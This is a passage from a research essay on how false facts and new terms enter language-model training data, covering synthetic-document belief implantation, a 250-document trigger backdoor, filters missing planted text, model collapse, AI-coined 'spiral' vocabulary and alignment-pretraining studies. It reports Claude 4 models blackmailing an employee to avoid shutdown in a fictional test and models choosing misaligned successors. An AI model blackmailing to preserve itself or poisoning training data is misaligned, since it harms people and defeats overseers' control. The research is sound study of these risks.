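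In these experiments, half of the training documents concerned a single false fact, a far higher concentration than on the web. As a side effect, some models brought the fact up where it did not belong. A model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this problem, and adding a special label to the synthetic documents reduced it further. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's internal activity. An AI agent with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the model. A term spread thinly across the web might leave no such traces, and a model might not learn it at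 all.

### Unfamiliar names and famous fictions

Learning one false fact may make a model more likely to accept other made-up things as real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They then asked whether various names were real or fictional, including some they had made up for the test, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Casparian Prize".

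The average probability the model gave "real" for the made-up names rose from 0.8% before the extra training to 34.3% afterwards, even though the training documents had nothing to do with those names. For famous fictions such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%. Confidence in real things hardly changed. The researchers measured the probability of a single word with no reasoning beforehand, so the trained models might do better if they could reason first.

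Sutradhar and Roger also trained models to treat any fact in a special part of the prompt as background knowledge. They gave one of these models a sentence about the "Steinmann thermal compression effect", which does not exist, and asked for a technical report on an earthquake zone. The model's report included details that were not in the prompt. It named Hermann Steinmann as the discoverer, dated the theory to 1909 and described a project that supposedly confirmed it between 1996 and 2006. Because the special training encouraged such answers, the example doesn't show how often ordinary models would invent such details.

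Unfamiliar statements can also make a model's answers about real things less stable. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements at the start of a prompt as if they were true, then asked 21 models about real facts. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city where SpongeBob lives. Others used made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

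When given the made-up statements about cities, the median model rejected a little over half of the true city statements it had previously accepted. When given fictional ones, it rejected 17% to 27%. For word definitions, the figures were 49% to 67% after made-up statements and 29% to 34% after fictional ones. Probes of the models' internal activity showed much smaller changes, below 8% in every subject.

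Dies and colleagues did not train the models on these statements or test whether the models came to accept them, so their result shows what happens when a system retrieves strange material, not what a model learns from it. Famous fictions may have done less damage in both studies because many web pages identify Hogwarts as fictional, while no page does this for a newly invented name.

### Repeating a claim and using it

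A model that gives a planted answer to a direct question may not rely on it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models gave the false one a higher probability in 96% to 100% of cases.

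The researchers then used the models' knowledge in a guessing game. A fixed rule chose one of eight cities based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four listed cities. The rule chose the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. The short, repetitive training sentences may partly explain the low rate, since Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents produced deeper learning.

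Tian and Rizoiu also studied a framing from real life. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires, but Facebook posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

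In 15 of 36 answers, the model trained on the false posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers came from prompts that had not mentioned arson. The model often repeated the story without the false number. When the researchers changed the number in the posts to the correct 24 but kept the wording about arrests, the model still described arson arrests. Correcting only the number would therefore have left the misleading framing in place.

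This is better evidence about framings than the experiments with capitals, because the posts changed how the model described a subject that was presumably already in its training data. But the results varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12, and the posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text, a far larger share than a few posts would have in a collection of web pages.

### The 250-document result

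A much smaller share can be enough to cause a narrow fault. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They added a few hundred documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a particular string of characters, known as a trigger.

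One hundred documents were not enough for the attack, but 250 worked on models of every size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If the number of documents matters more than their percentage, ordinary text dilutes the effect of a small set of pages less than one might expect.

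In the experiment with 250 documents, the model had to learn only one response to one unusual string, and no other documents taught it to respond differently. It behaved normally without that string, so most users would never see the fault. A model that had accepted a concept would use it in answers to ordinary questions, give it a consistent meaning and relate it to other ideas, even if some of its training pages disagreed. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 web pages can establish a term, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple faults with low stakes.

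Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is closer to what a concept requires, but they added the documents to a finished model instead of training one from scratch. Neither figure is enough to work out how many pages the seller of Ulvexa would need.

Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. When Souly and colleagues trained models further on ordinary text, a similar fault appeared less reliably. They did not test whether faults survive the full training that turns a model into a chatbot. Graf and colleagues tested a simple version of that training on small models that had learned to favour one company over a rival. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one about eleven times larger kept less than 15%. New terms may not fade in the same way, because a preference for a company is more like an attitude than a definition.

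### Lost variety and added content

Model collapse is a different danger of training on machine-written text. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), after training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or meaningless text. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

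Random sampling alone is enough to cause the early losses. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses a rare term, and a model writes 1,000 texts that match this rate on average. The probability that none of them contains the term is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Then neither the next model nor any model after it can learn the term from these texts. A term found in one text in ten would practically never disappear this way.

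Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new machine-generated data to everything collected before. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the data accumulate, the original error is multiplied by

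1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large as in the first generation with replacement, but only about 1.55 times as large with accumulation. In experiments with small language models, keeping the original data also prevented the decline.

The web is more like the case where data accumulates, since old human writing remains available and people keep adding to it. Newer models have also become more capable even as machine text online has increased. A general collapse therefore seems unlikely at present, but models could lose rare words or minority views without a noticeable drop in overall performance. Human text can also remain on the web but go unused, as when it disappeared from the top search results in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

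Models lose content in model collapse but gain it when they learn a false term. Keeping all the human writing from before 2022 would help preserve rare words, but it would not remove Ulvexa from newer pages. Both problems can arise when a model keeps producing the same content. Before Brzozowski and Chung looked for invented experts online, Brzozowski and others had found the name Elena Rodriguez in models trained on text that Claude had written. The name turned up in training on five unrelated subjects. A varied set of human authors would have used many names, but Claude kept using this one, and the later models learned it.

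### What filters catch

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect. To measure how well this removes planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted passages into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through filters used to build real training sets. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed an English-language check, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality check. About 5.5% of the original pages passed all three stages.

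However, 7.2% of comparable pages with their original text also survived, which was not a significantly different rate, so the filters were not detecting the planted text. Filters of this kind check whether a page looks like useful English prose, and a well-written page about a nonexistent supplement can pass.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the odd strings that could act as triggers, but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change what a model believes. Rewriting therefore protects better against hidden triggers than against plausible false statements. It also produces new paraphrases, which duplicate filters can miss.

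A developer could avoid most machine-written text by using only pages archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That cutoff would exclude bixonimania, but not "fluffle" or the earliest papers that used "vegetative electron microscopy". It would also exclude every useful term coined since. The developer would have to use the archive's dates rather than those on the pages, because people can backdate their work, as some Zenodo uploaders did.

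Records of a text's provenance (where it came from and how it was made) could in principle solve more of the problem. A developer could use them to group pages with a common origin and count each group once. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, trial identifiers helped a model do this with papers, but the papers were in its prompt, and the identifiers came from an established registry.

Web pages rarely come with such records, and somebody planting a term would have reason to omit or falsify them. Even an accurate record doesn't necessarily make a claim more reliable, since a person can write a false definition as easily as a model can. Without records, developers have to infer common origins from dates, links and wording, and Bara's results suggest that wording alone is a poor guide.

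## New terms and framings in writing about AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers often need names for things that nobody has observed yet, such as a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it. Developers also train models on what these researchers write, so their descriptions of how AI systems might misbehave could affect how those systems behave.

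### Is the vocabulary especially exposed?

A poorly founded term might spread more easily in alignment research because the field is young, much of its writing appears on forums and preprint servers, its writers often coin terms, and AI systems now do some of the research.

Any new term starts with hardly any pages about it, whether in alignment, law or medicine, so the youth of the alignment field matters less than it seems. Alignment may have more new terms for its size than older fields do, without any one of them being easier to exploit.

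Important work does appear on forums. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team was moving to what they called "pragmatic interpretability". Interpretability is the study of how models work inside, and LessWrong is a forum where established users can post without prior approval. Preprint servers check papers only lightly, and some are struggling with the volume. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, reports that it turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. This suggests that it received many submissions, but doesn't show that they contained many invented terms. Peer review would not necessarily have kept such terms out, since journals have also published nonsense terms, including bixonimania.

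Nobody has counted how often alignment researchers coin terms, but examples are easy to find. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an "alignment prior", names a field of study after its own title, and adopts "self-fulfilling misalignment" from a 2025 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Other fields may coin terms just as often.

The most distinctive reason is the growing role of AI systems in research. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes AI agents that proposed and tested ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models. Agents that invent methods will presumably name some of them, and groups of chatbots readily coined words in the Korean experiment. But other researchers would still have to adopt the names for them to become established.

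### How people adopted "mesa-optimizer"

"Mesa-optimizer" is an example of a term that people coined and that came into use. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three colleagues introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), before language models could have written such a paper.

Training searches for weights that make a model score well on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting model might also work by searching, comparing possible actions or plans and choosing the one that scores best on an objective represented inside the model. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer, using a Greek prefix as the opposite of "meta". Its objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on, much as evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who plan for other things.

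The definition of an optimizer also excluded objects such as a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so. The term helped people distinguish between training a model on the wrong objective and training it on the right one but still getting a model that pursues something else.

In December 2019, Matthew Barnett asked on LessWrong whether the term was too narrow, since a model could behave badly in new situations without searching for anything. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later studied this behaviour as "goal misgeneralization". They trained an agent to play a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. They could show this without knowing whether the agent was searching internally.

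Other researchers also found the original term useful. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported that small models trained to predict sequences had learned to carry out an optimization procedure as they processed the input. They ran their own experiments, so they count as an independent source. But their models were optimizing predictions of the sequence, not pursuing a goal that might conflict with people's goals. "Mesa-optimizer" therefore has independent users, has been in use since 2019 and draws a distinction, although its meaning has shifted.

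### The spiral vocabulary

The "spiral" vocabulary is the best-documented set of terms from machine-written text in this area. Adele Lopez described it in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) after reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand.

In April 2025, many users began to report that they had "awakened" ChatGPT. They posted long texts it had written about consciousness, recursion and "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity and self-awareness. Users and their chatbot personas called themselves "dyads", and some users received the title "Flamebearer". "Seeds" were prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, while "spores" were files for restoring a particular persona. The personas often used the word "ache", which Lopez takes to mean the lack of continuity after a chat ends.

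Some users were upset to find others posting what they had thought were their own insights, so Lopez thinks the main themes usually arose independently. But nearly all the cases went back to ChatGPT, probably to the model GPT-4o, and users shared seeds with each other. Lopez leaves open whether "ache" spread by copying or the model kept producing it on its own. Either way, many posts about the Spiral would not amount to as many independent sources.

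The meanings were also loose. Some personas wrote messages entirely in emojis and alchemical symbols, and Lopez asked several models to translate one. Some of the translations shared the theme that minds should not be confined, but differed on almost everything else. Kimi K2 translated the message as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think.

Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Lopez suspects that the withdrawal caused the decline. If so, the vocabulary depended heavily on one product. Some users had published manifestos for later models to learn from, hoping to make the vocabulary last. Lopez advised AI companies to leave this material out of their training data.

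Alignment writers picked up a term from this episode, Lopez's own label "Spiral Personas". *Persona Parasitology*, a post from February 2026, starts from this label and uses the science of parasites to make predictions about such personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* repeats much of Lopez's account nearly word for word. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post co-drafted with AI, credits Lopez with having "established the empirical record", although Lopez had written that it was still unclear what was going on. An essay called *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises Lopez for naming the dyad and the ache, words Lopez had found users and personas already using. All four rely on Lopez's reading of Reddit for the history of the vocabulary, although a reader could take them for a small literature.

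People also supplied the most contested framing. Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs and led users to spread them. One reader objected that somebody who believes a chatbot is a sentient being in distress has an ordinary reason to help it. The reader added that an account that omits such beliefs can't explain why people spread these texts and not others. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't affect whether a persona behaves like a parasite.

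No machine-coined term can be shown to have entered mainstream alignment research. Alignment writers mention "Flamebearer" as a word used by the people they study, not as one of their own. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that there are none, because authors seldom record which words came from a chatbot.

### LessWrong's rules for machine text

If forums required authors to record this, terms would be easier to trace. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested a different rule in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (2024), under which people could post machine-written text as their own contribution only after improving it until it was worth reading "and training on".

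LessWrong adopted a similar policy in March 2025. Established users had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of machine-assisted text, vouch for all of it and avoid the typical chatbot style. First-time writers could not use any AI text. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced very unevenly on established users.

In March 2026, LessWrong introduced labelled blocks for what it calls "LLM output". The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Authors may still use a model for research or light editing, but a passage doesn't count as human-written if they "borrow language" from the model. The site automatically rejects posts, including those by established users, if the text outside the blocks scores too high on its detector for machine text.

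The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. If a model wrote a sentence and the author can't say why it sounds so confident, the author has misinformed the reader. The moderators also warn that a model editing a draft may swap words and change the meaning without the author noticing. This is a particular risk in alignment writing, which relies on fine distinctions. For example, replacing "mesa-optimizer" with "agent" would remove the claim that the system performs an internal search.

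Nanda objected that the policy would put careful work under a label that readers associate with junk. Nanda often dictates a draft, has Gemini rewrite it in the style of earlier posts, and then edits the result. A model had helped substantially with several popular posts, including the announcement of pragmatic interpretability. A moderator replied that cleaning up dictation was fine if the editing was light, and another said that none of Nanda's posts would have triggered the detector.

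Nothing suggests that a model coined "pragmatic interpretability", and Nanda says that most of the wording in such posts is human. But a later reader can't use the detector or the absence of a label to work out which words came from Gemini. A detector that judges whole passages is unlikely to detect a single term taken from a model.

Other users objected that people and models often produce a text together, so it has no separate human and machine parts to label. One critic argued that models help non-native English speakers, that detectors sometimes flag human writing, and that honest authors would give up a useful tool while others ignored the rule. The moderators answered that even experienced users often misjudge whether machine-edited text still conveys what they mean.

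*LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, a 2026 post, explains how such misjudgements could affect many authors in the same way. A writer may approve a model's sentence because it is close to what they had in mind, even though they would have chosen other words or hedged elsewhere. If many writers do this with the same few models, their texts will lean in the same direction. The argument is based on one reader's impressions rather than measurements, but it applies to framings at least as much as to style.

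In November 2024, LessWrong also began testing a tool that uses a model to pick out unfamiliar terms in a post and draft glossary entries for them. By default, readers see only the entries that the post's author has approved. Such entries can help newcomers follow the site's vocabulary, but a definition can also make a term look more settled than it is, and a model may define an odd coinage as if it were a familiar concept. The author's approval guards against wrong definitions but does not help readers judge whether anyone else uses the term.

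### Misleading words that people chose

Well-established terms can mislead too. In an older essay, Turner argues that alignment researchers have confused themselves with suggestive words such as "reward", "agent", "power-seeking" and "mesa objective". In reinforcement learning, for example, the "reward" is a number that a training program uses to adjust a model's weights. But the word suggests something the model wants, which makes it easy to assume, without evidence about the model itself, that a trained model will try to get more of it.

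Turner draws on a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. He suggested that they name such a part "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. Turner accepts that some suggestive terms are useful and that researchers need shared words to communicate, but recommends replacing suggestive terms with literal descriptions, at least in private thought.

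Critics of the AI industry have made a related complaint about "glosslighting", a term LaCroix and colleagues introduced in 2026 for using a word with a narrow technical definition to evoke its everyday meaning. Their examples include "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment" itself. Glosslighting lets someone benefit from the familiar word and retreat to the technical definition when challenged.

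A second group used the new term within months. Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) reports on a November study in *AI and Ethics*. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent worked on the study with the student Ayana Hussain and others. The university describes glosslighting as using a glossary of words to manipulate how people understand the technology. The study's examples include "the cloud", which draws attention away from data centres and their energy use, and "superintelligence" and "existential risk", which it says distract from present harms.

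This meaning is broader than the original one. The term "the cloud" can obscure a building full of servers without anyone retreating to a technical definition. The study is also better evidence about what words leave out than about why people chose them. Vincent says the language of AI is "intentionally confusing", but philosophers were discussing existential risk long before today's AI companies existed. Establishing intent requires evidence about the people who introduced or promoted each term, which a list of misleading terms does not provide.

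Ambiguity can also be useful. The blog post *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (Making Science Public, 2026) responds to work by LaCroix and colleagues that builds on the blogger's earlier research. That research found that people use words with several meanings to joke, to bond and to keep a conversation going. The post says the newer work gives these insights a "darker inflection". People created the ambiguity in all of these terms, whether harmless or manipulative, without help from a language model.

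### Text about AI as training data

Turner's phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" describes how such words might affect AI models as well as human readers. If a model's training data mostly portray AI systems as deceitful, the model may act deceitfully when told that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI.

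The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after removing the roughly 9% of documents that contained words associated with AI or with hostile nonhuman minds. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents in which AI systems gave in to a temptation, and the other got documents in which they resisted it, with an explanation of why.

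The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
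|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, which is only about what a model choosing at random would score, and they didn't raise it at all on the textbook questions. The good examples lowered the rate to 9%, which is stronger evidence of an effect, especially since the improvement carried over to situations that the documents had not covered.

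These results were measured before post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a useful assistant. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already seen it described. In some other versions of the experiment, which added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the harm lasted.

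The models were small and only chose between two written options, so the experiment doesn't show what a capable agent would do with real tools. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat each training run, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where an AI agent learns from company emails that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI characters behave.

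To change those expectations, they trained models on machine-written stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training only on examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

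Kutasov and colleagues think the model probably learned its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not compare models trained with and without it. Press coverage made this framing simpler and firmer, without any need for a machine to repeat it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) put science fiction in the headline and quoted Anthropic as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil. The gap in safety training, which the researchers could address directly, makes a less interesting story.

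A later Anthropic statement, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The statement summarises experience rather than retesting the stories, and it is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training on cases resembling a test improved the test score without improving behaviour in broader audits. Stories and explanations carried over better in their experiments, but they do not know which features of the stories were responsible. Lindsey's statement is a reason not to assume that good stories will work everywhere.

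### The effect of a story and the effect of a term

None of these experiments shows that a new term changed how a model behaved. The synthetic documents differed in what the AI did and why, so any effect could have come from the example, the reasoning or the general attitude to AI. Removing documents that contained certain words did not isolate the effect of the words either, because it also removed the stories and arguments in those documents.

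In the closest result, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one test when the AI in an otherwise similar scenario had a name other than Claude. But the term "Claude" was not new to this model, since extensive safety training had already connected the name with good behaviour. Slocum and colleagues showed that models can learn invented facts from documents, but a model can learn what a word means without becoming more likely to do what the word describes.

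McDermott's test suggests how researchers could separate the two effects. They could train two models on documents about AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals. The two sets of documents would be identical, except that one would use the term "scheming" for this behaviour and the other would use "G0034", with the same definition. If the model trained on "scheming" misbehaved more often, the familiar word would have had an effect beyond that of the story.
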